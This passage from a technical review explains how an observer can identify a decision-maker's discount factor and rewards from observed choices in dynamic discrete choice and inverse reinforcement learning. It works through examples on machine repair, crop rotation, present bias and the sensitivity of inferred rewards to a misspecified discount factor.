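Equal moving costs give an action the same reward in two states. Hao and colleagues study a broader class of restrictions, allowing any known linear relation among the rewards. For example, the effect of one circumstance on the reward might not depend on another, as when the cost of entering a market is the same in good and bad years. Or a firm's costs might double when all its input prices double.

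Their main result requires more than |S| such equalities, varied enough to determine every reward once γ is known. The remaining equalities then become polynomial equations in γ. The result does not require setting the reward of a reference action to zero, a convention that can distort predictions. In some models, the restrictions identify γ even though they leave part of the reward undetermined. Hao and colleagues illustrate this with a firm whose equipment has an unknown resale value. The true discount factor, 0.95, is the only value that satisfies all the equations, but the firm's costs remain unknown.

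Knowing only that a reward rises with some quantity, or that it rises at a decreasing rate, can also help an observer identify the discount factor. Such inequality restrictions generally leave a range of values instead of a single one. In one simulated market with a true discount factor of 0.95, several inequalities together narrowed the range to between 0.939 and 0.972. This example uses exact choice probabilities, so the range does not account for sampling error.

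Hao and colleagues model competing firms, each with its own rewards and discount factor, and their method treats each firm separately. It does not require a shared reward, unlike the method of Yao, Pan and colleagues. In a simulation with three firms, it recovered discount factors of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. If the firms are known to have the same discount factor, the observer can combine their restrictions. The same approach could apply to an assistant's principals if the observer has believable restrictions for each of them.

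Hao and colleagues also applied the method to real decisions by farmers in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023. Planting corn two years in a row brings in revenue but depletes the soil, while soybeans add nitrogen that helps the next crop. The choice therefore depends partly on how much the farmer cares about next year. The data came from satellite images of 583,390 small plots, which Hao and colleagues treated as separate fields.

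Since fields clearly differed, they sorted them statistically into three types, each with its own rewards and discount factor. They set the reward of soybeans to zero and assumed that the reward of planting corn after corn does not fall as corn becomes more profitable relative to soybeans. That left the following ranges:

| Type of field | Share of fields | Plants corn after corn | Annual discount factors that fit |
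|---|---|---|---|
| Rotators | 49.5% | 2–5% | none |
| Partial rotators | 33.1% | 39–43% | 0.681 to 0.848 |
| Corn-heavy | 17.5% | 66–83% | not reported |

For partial rotators, both ends of the range come from how the share of continuous corn changes with profitability. Between low and medium profitability, the share rises from 38.5 to 43.1 per cent, while the future cost of depleting the soil shrinks. If farmers were very patient, the smaller future cost alone would raise the share by more than this, so the immediate reward would have to fall, which would violate the assumption. Between medium and high profitability, the share falls to 41.6 per cent as the future cost grows. Very impatient farmers would give that cost little weight, so the fall would again require a lower immediate reward.

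The lower end therefore depends on a decline of one and a half percentage points. When Hao and colleagues sorted the fields with two simpler methods, the range for partial rotators became 0 to 0.954 with one and 0 to 0.771 with the other. They also used only 16 annual changes to estimate how profitability changes from year to year, and they smoothed those estimates. Without the smoothing, the range was 0.459 to 0.629, which does not overlap the original range. None of these ranges accounts for sampling error, so the study is better evidence that the method can be used than that these farmers have a discount factor near 0.75.

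According to Hao and colleagues, there is no solution for rotators because the assumption about rewards fails. These fields almost never have corn twice in a row, regardless of market conditions. The corn-heavy fields are also left out, so the method gives an answer for only a third of the county.

### Are the restrictions believable?

One of the clearest applications of an exclusion restriction uses a Belgian programme that subsidised the electricity households would produce from solar panels, instead of the panels themselves. De Groote and Verboven (2019), in *Subsidies and Time Discounting in New Technology Adoption*, inferred households' discount factor from how demand responded to changes in those future payments. They found that households discounted the payments at about 15 per cent a year, when the market interest rate was about 3 per cent. At 15 per cent, a payment ten years away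 is worth about a quarter of its face value today, compared with about three quarters at 3 per cent. Households would pay only about half a euro upfront for benefits worth one euro at the market rate, so De Groote and Verboven conclude that an upfront subsidy would have cost the government much less.

The restriction is fairly convincing here. A higher payment for next year's electricity does not make a panel cheaper or more attractive on the day of installation, and the cost now and the payments later are both measured in money. An earlier version of the study, *Subsidies and Myopia in Technology Adoption*, explains that the subsidies changed on dates announced in advance. That gives researchers clear variation, but it could also weaken the restriction, because advertising may increase before a cut and the resulting rush to install would look like concern for the future.

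The restriction also does not guarantee that the 15 per cent measures only impatience. Households would undervalue the subsidy if they doubted the government would keep paying or if they could not borrow to buy the panels, and the method would attribute both effects to discounting.

American insurance for prescription drugs is a weaker example. Abbring and Daljord describe a study by Finkelstein and colleagues in which patients paid 25 per cent of their drug costs while total spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and the full cost between $2,510 and $5,726. A short-sighted patient would cut back only after passing $2,510, while one who looks ahead would start to economise before reaching it. The exclusion restriction is that a given drug is worth the same to a patient at any level of spending below $2,510. But someone who has spent $2,400 by October is probably sicker than someone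 who has spent $800, and may need the next prescription more. That greater need would hide some of the economising by patients who look ahead, and make them seem more short-sighted than they are.

Aguirregabiria and colleagues list other examples, including a study of mammograms that uses the age at which a woman's mother died. The assumption is that this age affects what a woman expects for her own health but not how she feels about having the test. That is hard to accept, because a woman whose mother died young may find the test more frightening or more reassuring on the day.

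Aguirregabiria and colleagues warn that most of these studies also assume a particular formula for the reward, and that it is unclear how much the results depend on it. To avoid this problem, Abbring and Daljord suggest first estimating γ from the equation that the exclusion restriction implies, which contains no rewards, and then estimating the rewards. A poor choice of formula would then distort the estimated rewards but not the estimated discount factor.

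## Choices that change as a deadline approaches

When decisions have a fixed deadline, observing the same state at two dates can supply an exclusion restriction. Suppose a firm rents a machine until a fixed date. A repair benefits the firm for longer with three years left on the contract than with one. If the machine's condition and the immediate reward of repairing it are the same at both dates, any change in how often the firm repairs it must come from a difference in future rewards.

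In models with a final date, Abbring and Daljord found that exclusion restrictions generally leave only finitely many possible discount factors. Liu and Lin (2026), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice with Backward Autoregressions*, assume that the rewards and the environment stay constant over time, instead of assuming that two states or actions have equal rewards. The observer doesn't have to know what the firm expects after the last recorded date.

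### A machine observed at three dates

In Liu and Lin's example, a machine is either in good condition or worn, and each period the firm keeps it in service or repairs it. If the firm keeps it, a good machine has a 25 per cent chance of being worn next period and a worn machine has a 75 per cent chance. A repair lowers either chance by 20 percentage points. With λ = 1, the firm behaves as follows:

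| Date | Repairs a good machine | Log odds | Repairs a worn machine | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.15% | −1.091 | 57.67% | 0.309 |
| 2 | 27.19% | −0.985 | 60.23% | 0.415 |
| 3 | 33.63% | −0.680 | 67.26% | 0.720 |

Repairs become more common because a good machine will be worth 2 more than a worn one after date 3. Liu and Lin used this difference to generate the table, but the observer does not know its size.

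Let vₜ be the value of a worn machine at date t minus the value of a good one. A repair changes the discounted future value by −0.2γvₜ₊₁, so the log odds of repair in state s at date t are

r(s,repair) − r(s,keep) − 0.2γvₜ₊₁

Subtracting the log odds at date 2 from those at date 1 removes both rewards. The difference is −0.1057 in both conditions, so γ(v₂ − v₃) = 0.5285. This does not yet identify γ, because v₂ − v₃ could be 0.66 with γ = 0.8, or 1.06 with γ = 0.5.

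The third date provides another difference, −0.3051, so γ(v₃ − v₄) = 1.525. The Bellman equation connects the two changes in value:

vₜ = c + hₜ + 0.5γvₜ₊₁

Here c is the reward of keeping a worn machine minus that of keeping a good one, and hₜ is the same difference in −log π(keep|s), which the observer can calculate from the table. The 0.5 is there because a worn machine that the firm keeps is 50 percentage points more likely than a good one to be worn next period. Subtracting the equation for date 3 from the one for date 2 removes c:

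v₂ − v₃ = (h₂ − h₃) + 0.5γ(v₃ − v₄) = −0.102 + 0.5 × 1.525 = 0.661

Since γ(v₂ − v₃) is 0.5285, γ must be 0.5285/0.661, or 0.80. The observer does not need the value of v₄, because it enters only through γ(v₃ − v₄), which the observer already knows.

### More states can need more dates

With two states, the future affects the choice through a single number, v. With three states there are two differences in value, and the choices may reveal only their sum. If the two differences carry forward at different rates, that sum is not enough to work out the next step, and the observer needs another date. In general, Liu and Lin show that the log odds Lₜ satisfy

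Lₜ − Lₜ₊₁ = γa₁ₜ + γ²a₂ₜ + … + γ^q a_qₜ

where the observer can calculate every a from T and the choice probabilities at later dates. The number of terms q, called the order, depends on the environment, and the observer needs q + 2 dates to write down one such equation. The repair example has order one. The order never has to exceed the number of states minus one, so five dates always suffice for an equation with four states.

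Three dates are enough for an equation, regardless of the number of states, if the actions lead to states varied enough to pass Rolland and colleagues' rank test for two discount factors in one environment.

An equation of order q uses the next q changes in behaviour, so the last q changes in the record have no equation. Liu and Lin add a check that, at the proposed γ, a single set of values beyond the record can account for all of these changes. The check can rule out discount factors that satisfy every earlier equation. The discount factors that satisfy the equations and pass the check are exactly those that fit the record, and for each of them Liu and Lin construct constant rewards and final values that reproduce the choices. In the repair example, the check does not involve γ. It requires only that the log odds change by the same amount for good and worn machines between dates 2 and 3,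 which they do.

If behaviour never changes, every term in the equations is zero and every discount factor remains possible. The observer is no better off than with an ordinary record from one environment. Even with a deadline, behaviour may barely change until the end is near. The firm's log odds of repair rise by 0.305 between dates 2 and 3, and by 0.106 between dates 1 and 2. If we extend the example backwards, the two rises before that are only 0.037 and 0.013.

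### How much data the method needs

These changes are hard to measure. In the repair example, estimating γ with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 40,000 decisions in each condition at each of the three dates.

Liu and Lin simulated larger problems with four states, seven dates and a true discount factor γ of 0.8. They built environments of order one, two and three. With exact choice probabilities, identifying γ required three, four and five dates respectively. With one date fewer, any γ between 0 and 1 fitted the probabilities.

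They then estimated γ from simulated samples of 10,000 to one million paths, where a path is one run through the seven dates. They set the payoffs after the last date at two levels, chosen so that each path carried ten times as much information about γ at the higher level. In the order-one environment, raising the payoffs by about 40 per cent was enough, so a deadline with more at stake can be far more informative.

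At the higher level, with one million paths, the root mean squared error in the order-one environment was 0.055. When Liu and Lin used a longer equation than necessary and dropped the equations near the end of the record, the error rose to 0.305, no better than the 0.3 they would have got by ignoring the data and always answering 0.5. Putting the equations back reduced the error to 0.055 again.

Estimates were much less precise in the less informative environments. At order three and the lower level, the typical 95 per cent confidence set from 10,000 paths covered the whole range that Liu and Lin searched, from 0.02 to 0.98. With one million paths, it still covered about three quarters of that range.

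A million paths could come from a million people, but only if all of them have the same rewards and discount factor. An assistant that wants to learn one principal's discount factor has to use that person's own history. Liu and Lin simulated this case too, with one decision maker who faces the same seven-date deadline over and over. If the person makes one decision a day and has a deadline every week, their results look like this:

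| Deadlines observed | Time needed | Error at order one | Error at order three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 58 years | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| 30,000 | 575 years | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| 300,000 | 5,750 years | 0.06 | 0.44 |

The errors come from Liu and Lin's estimator. Maximum likelihood, which fits the rewards and the discount factor together, did better at order three, but its error was still 0.32 in the longest record. Both methods also had the advantage of an exact model of the environment.

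An observer who knows nothing about a person's rewards can learn almost nothing about their discount factor from a short history of their choices before deadlines. Knowing some of the rewards could let the observer learn more from the same history, because fewer combinations of rewards and discount factor would fit it.

### Recovering the reward when the discount factor is known

In the repair example, the observer can work out γ without knowing v₄, but needs v₄ to work out the rewards. If v₄ is −2, its true value, the table implies that keeping a worn machine brings the same immediate reward as keeping a good one. If v₄ were zero, meaning that the machine's condition made no difference after date 3, the same table would imply that keeping a worn machine brings 1.2 more immediate reward.

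Two earlier results on problems with a final date recover the reward by assuming that γ and the value of whatever follows the last date are known, which Liu and Lin do not assume. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) study environments in which each action has only one possible outcome (this is not the Kim who studied road crossing). With λ = 1, the probability of a whole path is then proportional to exp of its total discounted reward. The observer can therefore infer the differences between the paths' totals from how often each path occurs, and must then work back from the totals to the reward of each step.

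This requires enough variety in the paths. Suppose places fall into two groups, and every move takes a person from one group to the other. If c were added to every reward in the first group and c/γ subtracted from every reward in the second, the changes would cancel over each pair of moves, so no behaviour could reveal c. Kim and colleagues prove that, if the person can get from any state and action to any other, the reward is recoverable up to a constant over a long enough horizon exactly when no such regular cycle exists. One place where the person can stay put is enough to break the cycle. They therefore advise neuroscientists to let a mouse stand still in a maze if they want to infer its preferences from its path.

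Cao and colleagues extended this to environments with uncertain outcomes and to any known final reward. They require that, after some fixed number of steps, the person could be in any state, and that different sequences of actions lead to sufficiently different amounts of time in each state. The reward must also stay constant over time. If it can change from date to date, the observer can again choose any value function for each date before the last and find rewards that fit the person's choices.

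An observer who knows what follows the deadline could combine the two approaches by finding γ from the changes in behaviour and then solving for the reward. If the observer knew that v₄ was −2, they could work out both γ and the reward from the repair table.

### Do rewards stay the same near a deadline?

Liu and Lin's method requires constant rewards, and a small drift is enough to make it give the wrong discount factor. A firm with γ = 0.5 would produce the same repair table if its immediate reward for repairing rose by 0.06 between dates 1 and 2 and by 0.08 between dates 2 and 3. A firm that ignored the future would also produce that table if the rises were 0.11 and 0.31. Because these rises are the same for good and worn machines, the check on the final dates would not detect them.

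A person's feelings about an option could plausibly drift as a deadline approaches. A tenant may find a shabby flat more embarrassing once the landlord starts showing it to others, and a student may enjoy an evening out less in the week before an exam. The observer could remove drifts caused by the season or the weather by comparing people on the same day who have different amounts of time left, since these would affect them all equally, but this would not remove a feeling that grows because the deadline is near.

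People might also decide more carefully as a deadline approaches, which would lower λ. In the repair example, this would push the log odds down for a good machine and up for a worn one. The final check requires equal changes in both conditions, so it could detect this with enough data.

The shape of the noise also matters. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, consider someone who has to finish a task, such as paying a parking fine, by a fixed date. In each period, the person learns how costly or pleasant the task would be now, and either does it or waits. They prove that if the task is still undone, the chance of doing it in a given period never falls as the deadline approaches, whatever the person's time preferences, so a last-minute rush is not a sign of impatience or procrastination.

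They also prove a converse. If the observer doesn't know the distribution of the task's payoffs, any such pattern of finishing times fits every discount factor, even though the distribution is the same in every period. Liu and Lin avoid the problem by assuming Gumbel shocks, but Heidhues and Strack show how far such an assumption can mislead. In one of their examples, a person gives future payoffs full weight and has five periods to finish a task. An observer who knows the mean and variance of the payoffs, but wrongly assumes that they follow an extreme-value distribution, concludes that the person gives everything after the present only about 56 per cent of its full weight. The wrong model fits almost as well as the right one, so the observer would struggle to notice the mistake.

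Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, also assumes constant rewards and Gumbel shocks and uses changes over time to estimate both present bias and the discount factor.

An observer could drop the assumption of constant rewards and infer when they change, but this takes a great deal of data even when γ is known. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) look for the reward sequence that fits the choices with the fewest changes. They tested the method on a grid of 25 squares, using 50-step records in which the reward changed five times. With 200,000 records, it found about one of the five changes on average, and it needed eight million to find them all reliably. Shehab and colleagues note that with less data the method returns a simpler explanation with fewer changes. An observer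 who used it to test whether rewards were constant could therefore easily conclude that they were, even if they had changed.

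## Present bias, survival risk and wrong assumptions about discounting

The methods so far assume that each period of delay multiplies a reward's value by the same factor γ. If a person discounts in some other way, no single number describes how much they care about the future, but a method designed to estimate γ will usually return one anyway. Even when a single number fits, it may measure something other than impatience.

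### Discounting that depends on the delay

In experiments, people tend to discount short delays more steeply than long ones. *Hyperbolic discounting* describes this by giving a reward t periods away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k sets the steepness. If k = 1, the first period of delay halves a reward's value, while the tenth reduces the remaining value by only 9 per cent.

Economists often use a simpler formula called *quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, with weights of 1, αγ, αγ², αγ³ and so on. Here γ is the long-run discount factor, and the *present-bias factor* α is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks everything after the present by the same proportion. If α = 1, this is ordinary exponential discounting. (Papers usually write β for α and δ for γ.)

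Present bias can make people reverse their earlier plans. Suppose again that a person can take a reward of 1 or wait two more periods for a reward of 2, and that λ is 1. This person has α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and sometimes has to make a binding choice one period in advance:

| When the person chooses | Early reward, discounted | Later reward, discounted | Log odds of waiting | Waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
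| When the early reward is available | 1 | 0.81 | −0.19 | 45% |
| One period earlier | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 57% |

The person usually commits to waiting when asked in advance, but usually takes the early reward if the choice is still open when that reward arrives. An exponential discounter with fixed rewards can't do this, because moving both rewards one period further away multiplies the log odds of waiting by γ, which never changes their sign.

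An observer who knew both rewards but assumed exponential discounting would infer γ = 0.64 from the first row and γ = 0.82 from the second. Neither matches the person's long-run discount factor of 0.9.

Changing only the delay of the later reward, as in the earlier experiment with three delays, would not expose the bias. The log odds at a delay of d periods are now c + αγᵈx, so the ratio of the drops is still γ, and the observer correctly infers that γ is 0.9. But the observer also infers that the later reward is worth αx, which is 1 instead of 2, and so mistakes the present bias for a weaker liking for the later reward.

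### Foreseeing one's own reversals

How people with present bias act depends on whether they expect their preferences to change. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates this with a gym membership. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising in the next period has a reward of −16, and the benefits one period after that have a reward of 30. The person can go home at either stage for a reward of 0, and discounts hyperbolically with k = 1.

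Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks worthwhile. Once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and they would rather go home. Skalse and Abate distinguish three ways of dealing with this:

- A *resolute* person sticks to the original plan, so they buy the membership and exercise.
- A *naïve* person buys the membership because they expect to exercise, then goes home.
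- A *sophisticated* person foresees that they would go home, so they don't buy the membership.

With exponential discounting, all three would behave identically, because the best plan never changes as time passes. Skalse and Abate credit Strotz (1955) with showing that no other form of discounting has this property.

No exponential discounter with these rewards would buy a membership and then go home, because that loses 1 and gains nothing. But an observer who doesn't know the rewards can fit exponential discounting to the naïve person's behaviour by supposing that the person enjoys buying memberships.

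Skalse and Abate then ask what an observer can learn about the reward when they know how the person discounts. They define noisy versions of all three kinds of behaviour, in which the person plans as if their later choices will be free of mistakes. For naïve and sophisticated people, unlimited data determine the reward up to a generalised form of potential shaping, which again leaves an arbitrary number for each state unknown. The change in reward that each potential requires no longer has a simple formula, but it can be calculated by working backwards from the end. This requires a process that is certain to end, which Skalse and Abate assume because hyperbolic weights add up to infinity over an endless future. They leave the exact ambiguity for resolute people as an open question.

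The remaining ambiguity matters if an assistant acts on something other than the person's own discounting, for example to help them keep to their long-run plans. A noisy, sophisticated person with the gym rewards above and λ = 1 buys a membership on 27 per cent of occasions, and exercises on 27 per cent of the occasions when they have one. Someone for whom exercising has an immediate reward of −2 and a later reward of 2 would behave identically, because −2 + 2/2 is also −1. If an assistant plans with γ = 0.9, exercising is worth −16 + 27 = 11 for the first person and −2 + 1.8 = −0.2 for the second, so the assistant should buy a membership only for the first.

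Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is almost universal. In any process that is certain to end and in which actions affect what happens next, for every reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies at an exponential discount factor γ. The only exception is when γ equals the weight the person gives to the next period, which is 0.5 in the gym example. Even then, the problem returns in some environments if the two ways of discounting differ at a longer delay. The result covers resolute, naïve and sophisticated people.

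A standard algorithm, which assumes exponential discounting, can also mistake present bias for a dislike of exercise. Suppose it assumes that γ is 0.9 and is given that the benefits of exercise are worth 30. To explain why the sophisticated person exercises on only 27 per cent of occasions, it has to infer that exercising costs 28 instead of 16. An assistant that relied on this estimate would help the person avoid the gym.

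### Estimating present bias from choices

Present bias adds another unknown to a problem that was already underidentified. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov show in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that, for sophisticated people, every combination of α and γ fits a record of choices if the rewards are unrestricted. They then study how much exclusion restrictions can narrow the possibilities.

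Their simplest example has three periods. In the second period, only the third is still to come, and the person gives it a weight of αγ. An exclusion restriction on the second period's rewards can therefore identify the product αγ, but further restrictions on that period only identify the same product again. To separate α from γ, the observer also needs a restriction on the first period, when the person looks two periods ahead.

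In longer problems, two restrictions usually leave finitely many pairs of α and γ. If T is the last period and the restrictions apply to periods t₁ and t₂, there are at most (T − t₁)(T − t₂) pairs. With no final period, the maximum is the square of the number of states. These bounds do not apply in special cases, such as when the two restrictions repeat each other.

Estimating α and γ separately is much harder, because they affect behaviour in similar ways. A person with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 and one with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.75 both give the next period a weight of 0.45. They give the period after that weights of 0.405 and 0.338, so their log odds of choosing a reward worth 1 two periods away differ by less than 0.07. Near even odds, an observer who already knew everything else would still need about 3,500 choices for this difference to reach twice the sampling error. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov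 also report that, in simulations, the product αγ is easy to estimate precisely but α and γ are not.

Present bias is hard to detect partly because its clearest sign is a preference reversal, while an exclusion restriction measures how strongly people respond to a change in the future. A reversal therefore shows up only indirectly. An observer who assumes there is no present bias (α = 1) can use one restriction to find the discount factor γ, then check whether that value satisfies a second restriction. A mismatch is evidence of present bias, but errors in the estimated choice probabilities can easily create or hide one.

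Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov also applied their method to American households' margarine purchases. They assumed that a rival brand's price doesn't change how much a household enjoys the brand it buys today, but does affect its future purchases, because households become loyal to what they buy. This assumption gave them 3,400 usable pairs of states. An earlier study of the same data, which assumed exponential discounting, estimated a weekly discount factor of 0.41, at which a reward four weeks away keeps only 3 per cent of its weight. Present bias might help explain such a low estimate, but the results that would test this are unpublished because the authors lost access to the data and don't have clearance to release them.

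The method also requires people to be sophisticated. In 2015, Fang and Wang claimed to identify present bias, the discount factor and the degree of naïvety together, and applied their model to women's decisions about mammograms. Abbring and Daljord later showed that the main proof was incorrect and that the claim, even if true, would not imply identification.

Tsubota proves a more favourable result for sophisticated people in problems with a final date, where changes in their choices over time can uniquely identify α, γ and the rewards. According to Liu and Lin, this requires knowing that some rewards are equal, and Tsubota's estimator assumes that nothing after the final date has any value. Since Liu and Lin needed a very large number of choices before deadlines to estimate γ alone, one person's short history of choices is unlikely to reveal both γ and α.

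Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov suggest looking for people who choose to restrict their own future options. At the start of the gym example, a sophisticated person would gain 1 from a contract that forced them to exercise. An exponential discounter would gain nothing from losing the option to go home, and might want that option if they were tired that day. Willingness to pay for such a contract is therefore much more direct evidence of present bias. But a naïve person would see no need for the contract, so someone who refuses it may still be present-biased.

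### The risk that the future never arrives

An observer can also mistake an expectation of risk for impatience. Suppose a person has γ = 0.99 but expects a 9.1 per cent chance in each period that the process will end, so that later rewards never arrive. A supplier might go bankrupt, or the person might die. A reward d periods away then has a weight of 0.99ᵈ × 0.909ᵈ, or about 0.9ᵈ. Someone with γ = 0.9 who expects no such risk gives it about the same weight.

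Only the product of the discount factor and the chance of survival affects these two people's choices, so varying the delay does not tell them apart. In the earlier experiment, both would wait equally often at each of the three delays, and the same would be true at longer delays.

In the decision model, the risk of ending is part of the environment T. If the observer leaves it out of T, it becomes part of the estimate of γ. The omission does no harm until the risk changes. If someone guarantees the later reward, the first person waits two periods on 72 per cent of occasions instead of 65 per cent, while the second person's behaviour stays the same. A guaranteed reward five periods away is worth 95 per cent of its immediate value to the first person and 59 per cent to the second.

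An observer could use such a guarantee to measure γ. The observer could also count how often the process ends and divide the estimate of 0.9 by the survival rate of 0.909, which gives 0.99. But this second method works only if the person expects the true risk. If the person expects a risk of 5 per cent, their discount factor is 0.9/0.95, or about 0.95. If the risk depends on the person's state or actions, it no longer acts like a single lower discount factor, and that variation could help to separate risk from discounting.

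Uncertainty about the risk can produce choices that look like present bias. Suppose a person has no ordinary impatience and thinks the risk is equally likely to be zero or 50 per cent per period. The chance that a reward arrives is then 0.75 after one period and 0.625 after two. The person prefers 1 now to 1.3 next period, which has an expected value of only 0.98. But they also prefer 1.3 in two periods to 1 in one period, because the expected values are 0.81 and 0.75.

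This looks like the pattern in the waiting example, but the person will not abandon the plan. If the process is still going after one period, they have reason to think the risk is low. The chance of surviving the next period rises to 0.83, so the later reward is worth 1.08 and they still wait. Comparing near and distant choices made on the same day is therefore not enough to distinguish present bias from this kind of caution, and an observer needs to see whether people abandon their plans when the time comes.

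### Mistaken beliefs about what actions do

An observer can mistake a person's beliefs, such as beliefs about survival risk, for preferences. Most of the methods described so far assume that people know the true environment T. If people don't know it, the observer may attribute their mistakes to impatience.

Liu and Lin's machine example shows that an observer can completely confuse the two. A repair lowers the chance of wear next period by 20 percentage points, current wear raises it by 50 points, and the observer infers from the repair table that γ is 0.80.

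A second firm has the same rewards but γ = 0.95. It believes that a repair lowers the chance of wear by only about 17 points and that current wear raises the chance of future wear by only about 42 points, which are the true figures multiplied by 0.80/0.95. In the equations for the firm's choices, γ appears only as a multiplier of these two figures, so the lower figures exactly offset the higher γ. This firm would therefore repair its machines as often as the first one at every date. An observer who used the true probabilities would wrongly conclude that it had γ = 0.80, because the firm is fairly patient but underestimates what repairs achieve.

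Liu and Lin point out that An and colleagues (2021) use the same equations for the opposite purpose, fixing the discount factor to infer what people believe about the environment. Liu and Lin fix the beliefs and read the repair table as evidence of impatience. An and colleagues could fix γ at 0.95 and read the same table as evidence of mistaken beliefs, and the table alone is not enough to determine which reading is right.

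An assistant would respond differently in the two cases. It could help a firm with mistaken beliefs by telling it how well repairs work, and the firm would then repair more often. A firm with γ = 0.80 already knows this, so the information would not change how often it repairs.

### How wrong a reward can be when γ is slightly wrong

An observer who cannot measure γ may have to guess it. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a small error in the assumed γ does not guarantee a small error in the inferred reward.

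Their result depends on how one measures the distance between two reward functions. Comparing the rewards directly would be misleading, since doubling every reward changes the numbers but not the best behaviour. Skalse and Abate instead use a *STARC* distance. They first remove the parts of each reward function that don't affect how it ranks policies, such as potential shaping. They then rescale what is left to length one and take half the straight-line distance between the two results. The distance is 0 if the reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. At 0.5, the rescaled reward functions are 60 degrees apart.

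A method is *robust* up to a given distance if, for every possible true reward, the inferred reward is within that distance of it. Skalse and Abate prove that a method which assumes the wrong γ is not robust up to any distance below 0.5. This holds in every environment where actions make some difference, however close the assumed γ is to the true one. The result applies to perfectly consistent choice, soft-optimal choice, Boltzmann rationality and any other model in which potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged. They prove a similar theorem for errors in T.

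A small error in the assumed discount factor can reverse a recommendation. Suppose that an action costs 905 now and returns 1,000 next period. A person with γ = 0.9 values the return at 900, so the action is worth −5 to them, and they choose it less than 1 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes that γ is 0.89 thinks the person values the return at 890, and so infers a cost of only 895 to explain the same choices. If an assistant then uses this cost with the correct γ of 0.9, the action appears to be worth 5, and the assistant recommends it even though the person almost always avoids it.

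An error of only 0.01 in γ changed the value of the return by 10, more than the 5 at stake. An error of 0.0001 could do the same with a return of 100,000. Since the theorem allows rewards of any size, no error is small enough to be safe in every case.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a longer study by the same two authors, shows that a reward inferred with the wrong γ is also not guaranteed to have the same optimal policies as the true reward. An error in λ is much less serious because, under soft-optimal choice and Boltzmann rationality, it only multiplies the inferred rewards by a positive number, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

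These theorems compare the true and inferred rewards at the same discount factor, so they do not contradict the earlier result that a wrong γ can reproduce behaviour perfectly. In the example, an assistant that used both the wrong cost of 895 and the wrong γ of 0.89 would value the action at −5, as the person does.

Skalse and Abate leave it open whether a similar theorem holds for people who discount hyperbolically.

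### Worst cases and ordinary cases

One could object that these theorems describe rare cases. The example relied on a large cost and a large return that almost cancelled. In the original waiting example, an observer who assumed γ = 0.89 instead of 0.9 would infer that the later reward was worth 2.05 instead of 2, an error of only 2 per cent.

Suppose the observer has fixed the reward of one reference action correctly in every state. For any given record, the other inferred rewards then change smoothly with γ, so a small enough error does little harm. In the example with the return of 1,000, an observer who assumed 0.899 would infer a cost of 904 and still advise against the action. But how small the error must be depends on the true rewards, which the observer doesn't know, and by Skalse and Abate's theorem no single margin is safe for all rewards.

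They suggest that restricting the possible rewards could weaken the result, and that one could require the inferred reward to be probably, rather than always, close to the true one. A restriction helps only if it excludes the rewards that cause the problem without excluding the true one. Setting a minimum size for rewards would not be enough, because a reward function can be large and still consist almost entirely of losses and gains that cancel.

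Evidence from real data is mixed. Lau (2024), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, refitted Rust's model of bus engine replacement with several discount factors. He also used each version to predict what would happen if maintenance became 10 per cent cheaper:

| Discount factor | Replacement cost | Maintenance cost | Predicted chance of replacement at the highest mileage | Predicted gain in welfare |
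|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 7.98 | 0.012 | 9.7% | 0.31 |
| 0.95 | 8.57 | 0.005 | 7.8% | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | 9.64 | 0.003 | 6.4% | 0.93 |
| 0.9999 | 10.21 | 0.002 | 6.0% | 73.09 |

The estimated replacement cost rises by only 28 per cent over the whole range, but the estimated maintenance cost falls by a factor of about six. Maintenance costs build up with mileage over many periods. A patient manager gives more weight to these future costs, so even a small cost per period is enough to explain why he replaces an engine.

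The predicted gain in welfare grows more than two hundredfold, mostly because the benefits are added up over a longer effective future. Multiplying each gain by 1 − γ converts it into a constant gain per period, which falls from 0.047 to 0.007. A researcher would therefore conclude that a higher discount factor made cheaper maintenance much more valuable if they reported the total, but less valuable if they reported the gain per period.

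Lau also explains why the estimated costs change so steadily. When one action resets the state, as a new engine does, and its reward is fixed at zero, the inferred reward of every other action changes linearly with γ. The slope depends only on T and the observed choice probabilities, so the observer can calculate it in advance. This is much better than the worst case in the theorem, but the change can still be large. At a discount factor of 0.9999, lowering γ by 1 per cent raises the estimated maintenance cost by about a quarter.

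Lau's model also has only two unknown costs and assumes that maintenance costs rise in proportion to mileage. These restrictions exclude most of the rewards that lead to the theorem's pessimistic result. An assistant that uses a person's varied choices to learn what they want could rarely rely on such a simple formula.

The reply's larger weakness is that real errors in γ may not be small. Lau cites a study by Kong and colleagues (2022) that estimated separate discount factors for different groceries, ranging from 0.357 for mayonnaise to 0.999 for peanut butter. The values researchers usually assume could therefore be wrong by far more than 0.01. Hao and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ching and Osborne as evidence that allowing for greater impatience can substantially change conclusions about policy. Yao, Pan and colleagues found in their toy domain that when discount factors are badly wrong,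 even ordinary changes to the environment can significantly reduce performance.

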